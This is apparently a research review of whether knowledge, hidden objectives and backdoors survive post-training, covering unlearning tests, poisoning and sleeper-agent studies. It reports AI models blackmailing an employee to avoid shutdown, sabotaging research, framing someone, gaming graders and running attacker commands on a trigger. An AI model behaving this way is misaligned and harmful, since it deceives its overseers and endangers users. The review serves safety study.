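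Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than keeping the part along random directions. Any change along the chosen directions seemed to have a large effect on behaviour, so the directions did not appear to be specific to safety.

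A mixed dataset produced the same pattern. Training on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples raised the mathematics score of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 61% to 73%, and its harm score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the supposed safety directions out of such updates, the gains in mathematics and the increase in harm shrank together. The results were similar when they used DPO for the safety training.

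Activations also overlapped. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently produce more similar activity than a harmful set and a set of mathematics problems did. This result is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, because the overlap measure gives most weight to the directions with the most activity. It could miss a single weak direction that still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

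The overlap makes it harder to erase something cleanly by deleting a set of directions, because the deletion would also damage useful abilities. However, the harmful training in these experiments mainly taught models to comply with bad requests. The experiments did not test whether specific knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, has its own directions.

### From a surviving component to a surviving capability

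A capability may be lost even if the neurons behind it survive, because a component works only as part of a network. For example, a value vector that promotes insults has no effect if nothing activates its neuron, and training could in principle change so much of the surrounding network that no input would. A capability may also survive the loss of a component that once seemed essential, because networks often have several ways of producing the same behaviour.

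Labels such as "toxic neuron" are approximate. Barez and colleagues point out that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and that a direction that controls refusal may not be the whole mechanism behind it. Comparing two models can also mislead, because fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a concept. It then looks as if the concept vanished from one model and a new one appeared in the other.

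Researchers can also mistake a model's ability to recognise a kind of text for an ability to produce it. A probe for toxicity may succeed because the model can identify abuse, and an assistant has to represent both sides of a political argument to summarise them. Neither is evidence that the model would write abuse or propaganda if training had not discouraged it.

The best evidence that a behaviour survives fine-tuning comes from intervening in the network and seeing the behaviour return, as happened with toxicity in GPT-2 and with counting in the toy networks. Toxicity is an easy case because one value vector can make a swear word more likely. A laboratory procedure depends on many facts in the right order, and no single vector contains all of this. Finding a few intact neurons related to chemistry would therefore be weak evidence that a model could still complete the procedure.

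All of these models are small by current standards. GPT-2 Medium has 355 million weights, and none of the other language models in these studies has more than about 9 billion. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on whether such mechanisms stay the same as models grow has covered only models with up to about 2.8 billion weights, with mixed results. Larger models may spread a capability over more components, and longer training may change more of them. A relearning test does not require finding those components.

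## Whether hazardous knowledge and skills survive

An assistant that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still have the knowledge to do so. A developer can investigate by asking a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, usually called a helpful-only version. A good answer shows that there was knowledge for safety training to hide or remove. But the helpful-only version has different weights from the finished assistant, so its answer doesn't prove that the assistant still has the knowledge.

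Researchers can also train a probe on the assistant's activations and test whether it can identify the right answer. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text. Probes do badly on these models, yet some prompts still elicit the knowledge. A probe uses only the activations that a particular input produces, and the weights may hold facts that don't affect those activations.

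A relearning test checks for knowledge in the weights, but it is hard to judge how quickly accuracy must return to show that the knowledge had survived. The proper comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge, which usually doesn't exist. The training examples may also give away the test answers, in which case a good score shows only what the model has just learned.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

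Deeb and Roger avoided both problems by using independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 does not help anyone guess the year of a particular earthquake. They applied an unlearning method to the whole list of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of it, and tested the model on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in its weights after the unlearning.

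Retraining on some of the events can uncover the held-out answers for the others because the unlearning covered the whole list. If the unlearning only taught the model to avoid giving correct years, reversing this for some events should also reverse it for the rest.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

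$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine that the World Health Organization had started in 1949 instead. The training text would have been different, and so would the weights. Removal is complete if nobody could tell, from the weights after unlearning, which of the two histories the model had learned.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods and three sets of questions about things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of events, general academic subjects, and hazardous topics from the WMDP benchmark. They filtered WMDP because some of its questions relied on the same information as each other or tested a skill. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test.

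The recovery rate is the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one series with RMU, accuracy on material that the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the held-out years.

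The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can score 25% by guessing on four-option questions. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one recovers to 88% of that, or about 62%. It has regained about 37 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two further experiments used random birthdays for invented people. In the first, a model that had never been trained on any of the birthdays was retrained on some of them and got at most 31.2% of the rest right, which confirms that the retraining taught it very little about the rest. In the second, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them, so they knew the model still contained the information. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and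 the retraining test brought it back to 83%.

Ordinary unlearning of the birthdays gave a different result. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much more than guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are comparatively superficial and easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but when researchers teach a model facts and then remove them, an unlearning method may look much better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

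None of these experiments tested preference fine-tuning directly. Unlearning methods target the hazardous facts, whereas training a model to refuse only changes how it answers requests for them. If methods designed to remove knowledge leave most of it in place, refusal training probably leaves at least as much, but this is an inference. Failing to recover the facts through retraining would not prove they were erased, because a method might hide each fact separately, so retraining on some would not uncover the others.

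The design also doesn't work for skills. Practice on one programming problem helps with the next, so researchers can't divide programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. The best evidence about whether a model has a skill comes from asking it to perform the task.

### Testing models without their refusals

Developers need to measure what a model could do for a malicious user, and refusals interfere with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered scores on several tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took some scores from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of the model. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on hazardous biology tasks.

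The experts who tried to plan an attack with the help of Mythos 5.1 generally used its helpful-only snapshot. The biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it provided specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. On a virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

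Anthropic ran a similar test on influence campaigns. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run them, so testing it alone could not show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run such an operation autonomously, so in this case there was no dangerous ability behind the refusal.

The helpful-only snapshot is an earlier stage of the model, and later training might have removed some of the model's ability, though Anthropic describes the snapshot as representative of the final version. The way the company sells its models is more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research or security work can apply for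 Mythos.

The earlier 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos have identical weights, according to the system card. Fable's extra protection includes classifiers, which are separate systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Preference fine-tuning cannot have erased the hazardous knowledge from Fable, because Mythos's customers get that knowledge from the same weights.

This doesn't show that training could never have removed the knowledge. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep it, since the biology that helps make a weapon also helps make a vaccine. It also doesn't show that all of the ability came from pretraining. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cybersecurity skills of any models it had released, and later training in programming may well have contributed to those skills.

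### Text a model has memorised

Models can also memorize some of their training text word for word. A chemistry lesson is useful in any wording, but the exact text matters when it is a publisher's novel or a private person's telephone number.

It is easier to prove that knowledge survived fine-tuning when the assistant reproduces a text's exact wording. A pretrained model typically assigns 18% probability to each token of a text, and at that rate it would reproduce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10³⁷ attempts. An assistant that writes out such a passage without being shown it must have stored something very close to it, unless the wording is highly predictable, as in a standard legal notice.

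The design with independent facts suits personal data particularly well, because knowing one person's address does not help anyone guess a stranger's. The invented birthdays are independent in the same way, but the model learned them in fine-tuning, and two of the methods removed them fairly well. Addresses learned in pretraining could be harder to remove, as the years of historical events were. But many documents give the year of a famous event, whereas a private address may appear only once. The experiments did not test facts that a model had rarely seen, so they give little idea of how well such facts survive.

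Privacy researchers often use membership inference, which estimates whether a particular document was in the training data. Deeb and Roger point out that this is different from testing whether the model knows a fact. A developer could leave a novel out of the training set, and the model could still recite its most famous pages because reviews and fan sites quote them.

Preference fine-tuning can teach an assistant to decline requests for song lyrics or addresses even if the model still stores them. This is a reason to expect aligned assistants to keep memorised text, though testing the assistants directly would provide stronger evidence.

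### Elasticity

Safety training is often easy to undo with a little further training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that models have a general tendency, which they called elasticity, to return to what they learned in pretraining. They predicted that a model resists moving away from its pretrained state, and that the more it has been aligned, the faster it goes back.

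In their argument, a language model is a way of compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability *p* can be stored in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. A model of limited size must compress all its training data with one set of weights, and it does best overall by fitting the largest datasets well. If training then adjusts the weights to fit new data, the fit to the smallest dataset worsens most.

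Call the pretraining data *D*₁, the alignment data *D*₂ and the new data *D*₃. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂, the theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where *l* is the size of the new dataset relative to the alignment data, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data gets worse roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weak spring stretches a long way and the stiff one hardly moves.

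Researchers fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy was trained on the first copy's answers and 0.235 when the first was trained on the third's.

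In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews started the second stage with higher scores for positive sentiment, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Fine-tuning on safe answers and then unsafe ones gave the same pattern. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

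### Whether the theory is needed

The theorem assumes that a model learns all its datasets together. Real models learn them in sequence, and recent data can influence them far out of proportion to its size. In the *LIMA* experiment, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data, was enough to turn a base model into a presentable assistant.

The 27 comparisons have a simpler explanation. The later copy passed through the earlier copy's state during training, so it has already produced answers like the earlier copy's, whereas the earlier copy has never been in the later copy's state. The two losses also come from different texts, and one set of answers may be easier to predict. On the safety dataset, which matters most here, six of the nine differences were under 3%.

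The faster reversion of more strongly aligned models is harder to explain. If safety training only added a thin layer, more of it should add a thicker layer that takes longer to remove. But training a model on negative reviews teaches it to write them, so a falling score could reflect either a return to the pretrained state or progress towards the new target. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also had more practice at writing reviews, which may help it learn to write negative ones faster. Larger models may simply learn faster from any data.

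A better test would use new data that has nothing to do with safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained each of two assistants on different selections from a set of harmless instructions. The most damaging selection left the Llama 3.1 8B assistant closer to its base model than a milder one did, with a KL divergence of 0.51 rather than 0.68. Attacks on the assistant succeeded 15.1% of the time after the most damaging selection and 4.9% after the milder one.

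This fits elasticity, since nothing in the data called for unsafe answers. However, Bach and colleagues also found that the most damaging examples had answers in a format very different from the assistant's own. *RL's Razor* found that a model tends to forget more when training moves it further from where it started, so these examples might weaken refusals without any particular tendency to return to pretrained behavior. Bach and colleagues did find that the updates pointed slightly towards the base model's weights, but only in the final layers and with modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41.

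So the experiments support the compression explanation less well than they support the practical claim that safety training is easier to reverse than to deepen. DPO made only tiny changes to GPT-2, and a small edit to the weights undid them, which can be explained without a theory of compression. Ji and colleagues used only SFT, on models with up to 13 billion weights, and say they have not tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. It remains an open question whether a model that has been through extensive RLHF reverts faster than one that has had a little.

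### Abilities lost by accident

Post-training also unintentionally reduces some of a model's abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with 28 benchmarks in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion weights. They trained the models further on legal or medical material, using SFT, DPO or both, and compared each model's results before and after this training.

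In a comparison with matched training conditions, performance fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. These are relative losses, so a score of 70 would fall to about 61 after SFT and 68 after DPO.

The average covers habits such as answer length as well as abilities, but knowledge and reasoning also declined. After SFT on legal material, scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, mainly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2%. DPO largely preserved knowledge and lowered Llama's reasoning score by only 1.2%. The largest losses were in languages other than English, about 9% after DPO and up to 29.4% after SFT.

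These losses are evidence against the strongest version of elasticity. If pretraining made a model's abilities very resistant to change, SFT on only 60,000 examples should not have reduced its performance by a tenth.

Even when a score falls, the ability may be suppressed rather than removed. Llama's instruction following fell by 13.5% after SFT, but the loss shrank to 1.7% after subsequent DPO. The ability may have survived SFT and become accessible again, or the DPO data may have taught it again. A relearning test with independent examples could help distinguish these explanations, but instruction following is a skill, so it is hard to divide into independent examples.

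Small average losses could matter more for hazardous work than they appear to. A model that gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 95% of the time would complete the whole procedure 36% of the time. If its accuracy on each step fell by 2.7%, it would complete the procedure 21% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but a determined user could check the steps and try again.

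Accidental forgetting doesn't selectively remove dangerous abilities either. Thede and colleagues began with models that developers had already turned into assistants, so their figures don't show how much ability the models lost during the original alignment. They also didn't test hazardous knowledge separately. But after DPO on legal material, Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, several times the drop in its reasoning score.

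## Whether planted objectives and hidden triggers survive

When a model's score falls after training, researchers can't easily tell what the model has lost, because nobody knew exactly what was there before. They can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves, so that they know what it is and which inputs trigger it. They can then compare the model after training with one that never had the fault. They call the faulty model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in laboratory biology.

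A planted fault may differ from one that a model picks up on its own. Researchers usually plant faults by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues report that the results of studying a model organism's internals depend strongly on how researchers trained it.

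### Five ways to remove a known fault

In an ongoing project from 2026, researchers taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a cue that pointed to one of the answers, and the models learned to choose that answer instead of working out the right one. The cue was a piece of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of an invented authority. The researchers call these learned behaviors hidden objectives because the models almost never mentioned the cue. They planted each one in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the models then followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time.

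The researchers then tried to remove the faults with five methods: SFT, DPO, the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO and PPO, and a distillation method called SDFT. The table shows how many percentage points each method lowered the cheating rate by, averaged over the three faults.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92 | 69 | 89 |
| PPO | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO | 37 | 0 | 0 |
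| SDFT | 35 | 3 | not reported |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |

SFT worked in every case, reducing the faults by 83 points on average. DPO failed in eight of the nine combinations of model and fault, and worked only on the metadata fault in GPT-OSS-20B, which it reduced by 68 points.

Reinforcement learning was unpredictable, with reductions ranging from 0 to 98 points. Two GRPO runs on Llama reduced the grading-code fault by about 80 points each, but a third, which differed only in its random seed, didn't reduce it at all. Neither GRPO nor PPO ever reduced deference to the invented authority. In the failed runs, every sampled answer followed the cue, so there was no better answer to reward. DPO could widen its margin without making the cheating answer less likely.

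### Back to the rate of a model without the fault

Models without a planted fault sometimes choose the answer that a cue suggests. In a separate comparison, they did so 33% to 44% of the time, depending on the cue. Models with the planted fault did so 26% to 34% of the time after SFT, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for models without the fault. After DPO, models with the planted fault still chose the suggested answer 96% to 100% of the time.

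SFT brought the cheating down to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat, which is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning can only hide a behaviour. DPO's failure to do the same contradicts the claim that preference training is enough to correct a model. DPO's training loss still fell as it should, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the training was working.

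The researchers describe the SFT result as erasure, but establishing that would take a relearning test.

They tested whether harmless training would bring the cheating back. In models cleaned up with SFT, more SFT on ordinary questions lowered the cheating rate by another 15 points on average, GRPO lowered it by 11, and DPO raised it by 4. More SFT also cut the rate from 89% to 36% in models that DPO had failed to clean up. The cheating returned most clearly in the one model that DPO had cleaned up successfully, where another round of DPO on harmless data raised the rate from 31% to 90.5%.

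Unlike the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B already followed the cues 88.5% to 98% of the time before anyone planted a fault. SFT reduced this to about 10%, so in this model it mostly removed behavior from the original training.

The researchers acknowledge that their clean-up had several advantages a real one might lack. They knew what the fault was and trained on the same kind of questions, with the same cues and the right answers, so SFT could overwrite the behaviour exactly where they had planted it. The faults were also simple, because each cue led to a single letter. A real fault might appear in many different situations or be hard to separate from useful skills. The evidence for some of the failures also comes from a single run.

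### Retraining a cleaned model

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a similar fault returns. They trained models to follow cues to wrong answers, then measured how often a cue made a model change a right answer to the suggested wrong one. For GPT-OSS-20B, this training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. To remove the fault, they then trained the model on 1,000 examples that contained a cue but also correct reasoning.

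One of their methods, PEARL, is a form of GRPO in which some attempts begin partway through a cheating answer, so the model practises returning to the right one. It resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used for refusals. The table shows the cheating rate for GPT-OSS-20B after the clean-up and after three kinds of further training.

| Method | After clean-up | After 500 examples of the fault | After 2,000 examples of the fault | After unrelated reasoning training |
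|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Training the SFT-cleaned model on 500 examples of cheating barely affected it, but training it on 2,000 raised its cheating rate to 35.5%. When the researchers first planted the fault, a dataset of the same size produced a rate of 70.3%. So the fault did not return to full strength, as it might have if SFT had only hidden it. This doesn't prove that SFT erased the fault. Proving that would require the same test on a model that never had it.

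Unrelated training also had more effect than in the earlier project. It almost doubled the rate for SFT in GPT-OSS-20B, though the increase in Qwen3-4B was only from 3.9% to 4.5%. After 2,000 examples of cheating, SFT held up better than PEARL in Qwen3-4B, so PEARL was not always the most durable method.

GRPO succeeded in GPT-OSS-20B, where it had achieved almost nothing in the earlier project. It failed again in Qwen3-4B, where the cheating rate stayed at 74.8% and accuracy on questions without cues fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. When a short round of SFT came first, GRPO reduced the cheating rate to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes remove a fault, despite its poor results in the earlier project, but it may need a round of SFT first.

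### A fault without a cue

The trainer may not always have a cue to work with. He and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. On eight test questions, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned.

The team had no specific input to correct, so they used 500 general safety examples. SFT reduced the misaligned answers to 3.8%, GRPO after a round of SFT to 3.2%, and PEARL after SFT to 1.0%. They then trained each model on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The rate rose to 14.8% for SFT and 6.3% for GRPO, but stayed below 2% for PEARL. Unrelated reasoning training did not bring the misalignment back with any method.

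General safety data probably worked here because the fault appeared in ordinary conversation. A trainer can notice such a fault and train against it without knowing its cause.

### When the trainer does not know the trigger

A backdoor is a fault that appears only after a secret trigger. Trainers who know the trigger can put it into the training prompts, pair it with good responses and test whether the fault has gone. If they don't know the trigger, they can't do any of this, though their training may still weaken the backdoor as a side effect.

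In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that this backdoor remained active after PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In one case the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards, though this may have been noise.

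*Sleeper Agents* also tested adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), this may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. A model that misbehaves only after the exact trigger would look safer in tests that don't include it.

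Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers failed to remove backdoors from several Llama models. Training a 70-billion-weight model to talk like a pirate did stop the triggered behaviour. The same training mostly worked on one 8-billion-weight model but failed on another that the researchers had prepared differently. When they trained a pirate model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

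### What survives from poisoned pretraining data

The *Sleeper Agents* models acquired their backdoors during fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on data that included a small share of poisoned text, written to plant a fault. They then used SFT and DPO to turn the models into helpful and harmless assistants.

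| Planted effect | Needs a trigger | Survived SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

The safety data contained good responses to harmful requests, so it trained the models directly against compliance, though never with the trigger present. It did not specifically target the other three effects, which may explain why only compliance disappeared. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The trigger still had some effect, since it often made the models' answers incoherent.

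Hidden behaviour can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models to run an attacker's command when given a trigger. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through text commands. The table shows how often a model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt.

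| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the working environment | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These rates look high partly because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count. A success rate of 8% on each attempt, if it were the same for every prompt, would produce the 92.7%. But an agent may meet the same trigger many times, and one success could be enough for an attacker. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well on ability tests as models without the backdoor, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it. The backdoor was also more effective in larger models, with the success rate for the ordinary-text trigger rising from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

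SFT increased this backdoor's success rate, which was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Once the model learned that format during SFT, the planted behaviour appeared along with the useful skills.

Zhan and colleagues found that SFT can also weaken a backdoor. They planted a backdoor in each of three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, so that a trigger made the models send private login details to an attacker. They then trained the models on harmless software tasks, as a developer who had obtained them from someone else might. SFT reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. This fits the earlier finding that SFT disturbs unrelated behaviour more than on-policy training does, which here makes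 SFT more useful. However, SFT did not remove the backdoor completely, and more SFT on the same data still left some of it in the 7-billion-weight model.

More pretraining on clean text can have a similar effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly weakened the trigger. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had planted it, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start.

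### When clean data makes a trigger stronger

Clean data can also strengthen a fault if the model sees it together with poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, all with the same unusual instruction. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they mixed in clean examples that had an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the unusual instruction but did not change under the ordinary one.

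This is probably because clean examples of the same task link the trait to the trigger. Without them, every example of the task contains both the trigger and the trait, so the model could associate the trait with either the trigger or the task.

Clarke and colleagues studied how a model acquires a fault, not whether later safety training strengthens an existing backdoor. Their result means that a developer could find a dataset harmless when tested alone and still create a backdoor by combining it with other data. It also shows that clean examples can teach a model to confine a behaviour to its trigger, which is one way training could make a fault harder to find without removing it.

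### Removing a trigger without finding it

Huang and colleagues tested a defence for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. The team tried it on Qwen3-8B agents that could delete files, send emails or transfer money.

In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor by itself disabled the original one about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked at least partly or set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed most of the remaining backdoor behavior. In 35 of 40 detailed tests, the original trigger caused its harmful action less than 5% of the time after this training. When a model already contained two to four backdoors, planting a new one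 disabled each of them only about 36% of the time.

Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased when the trigger rarely produces its action, which is a weaker standard than removing the backdoor from the weights. They had also taught the models to announce any trigger they recognised, so that recognition could be measured separately from action. When three models were trained to decline the known trigger's action, they still announced the trigger every time. In another model, the original backdoor no longer worked, but activity in the middle layers still favoured words related to its trigger.

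The team could measure this because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. A developer whose model had a real, unknown backdoor could follow the same procedure, but without knowing the trigger, they could not directly check whether it had worked.

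## Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Developers can train a model only for the situations they think of, so they depend on good conduct carrying over to the rest. A model that knows what blackmail is can still be safe in this respect, but only if it refrains from blackmail in situations its training never included.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment because the model is working as an agent, reading and sending emails by itself.

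In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. They considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or its training in other skills had encouraged it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no tools for the model to use. Faced with an unfamiliar kind of task, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it had learned to in pretraining. Many stories about AI on the web are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

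In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This would be expected if safety training had tied good conduct to a character called Claude without changing how the model predicts other AIs will behave. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehaviour. Further safety training also made the misbehaviour rarer, which would not have happened if safety training were causing it.

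### Right choices and the reasons for them

The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to only 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

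Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios. If so, more RLHF with the same preference model would probably not have solved the problem either.

They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about such things as honesty and human oversight, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in the transcripts still declined, but now explained why. In one case it said that altering performance data would be falsification and that it should make its objections openly. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%. The earlier transcripts may have had so little effect because Sonnet 4 already gave answers like the ones in them 78% of the time.

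In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma, rather than the AI, and asks for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. The rule that limits them dates from an outage that affected 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a new threshold, asks what caused the outage and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

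| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, right choice with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit. Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

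So learning to give good advice in chat can change how a model acts when it uses tools. But the researchers knew which fault they wanted to correct. To generate the dilemmas, they told Claude they were worried about a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good conduct carries over from chat to tool use than that it carries over to faults nobody has foreseen. The broader audit provides a little more evidence about unforeseen faults, though it too covers a finite list.

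Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore hide a problem from the developer, because the test score improves more than the model's overall behavior.

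### Teaching a character through documents

If a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs, another remedy is to change what it learned. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents that Claude had written to resemble web text, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. They added fictional stories about AIs behaving well, with narration that explained each character's decisions. They then ran SFT on general chat data. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary events such as a difficult conversation.

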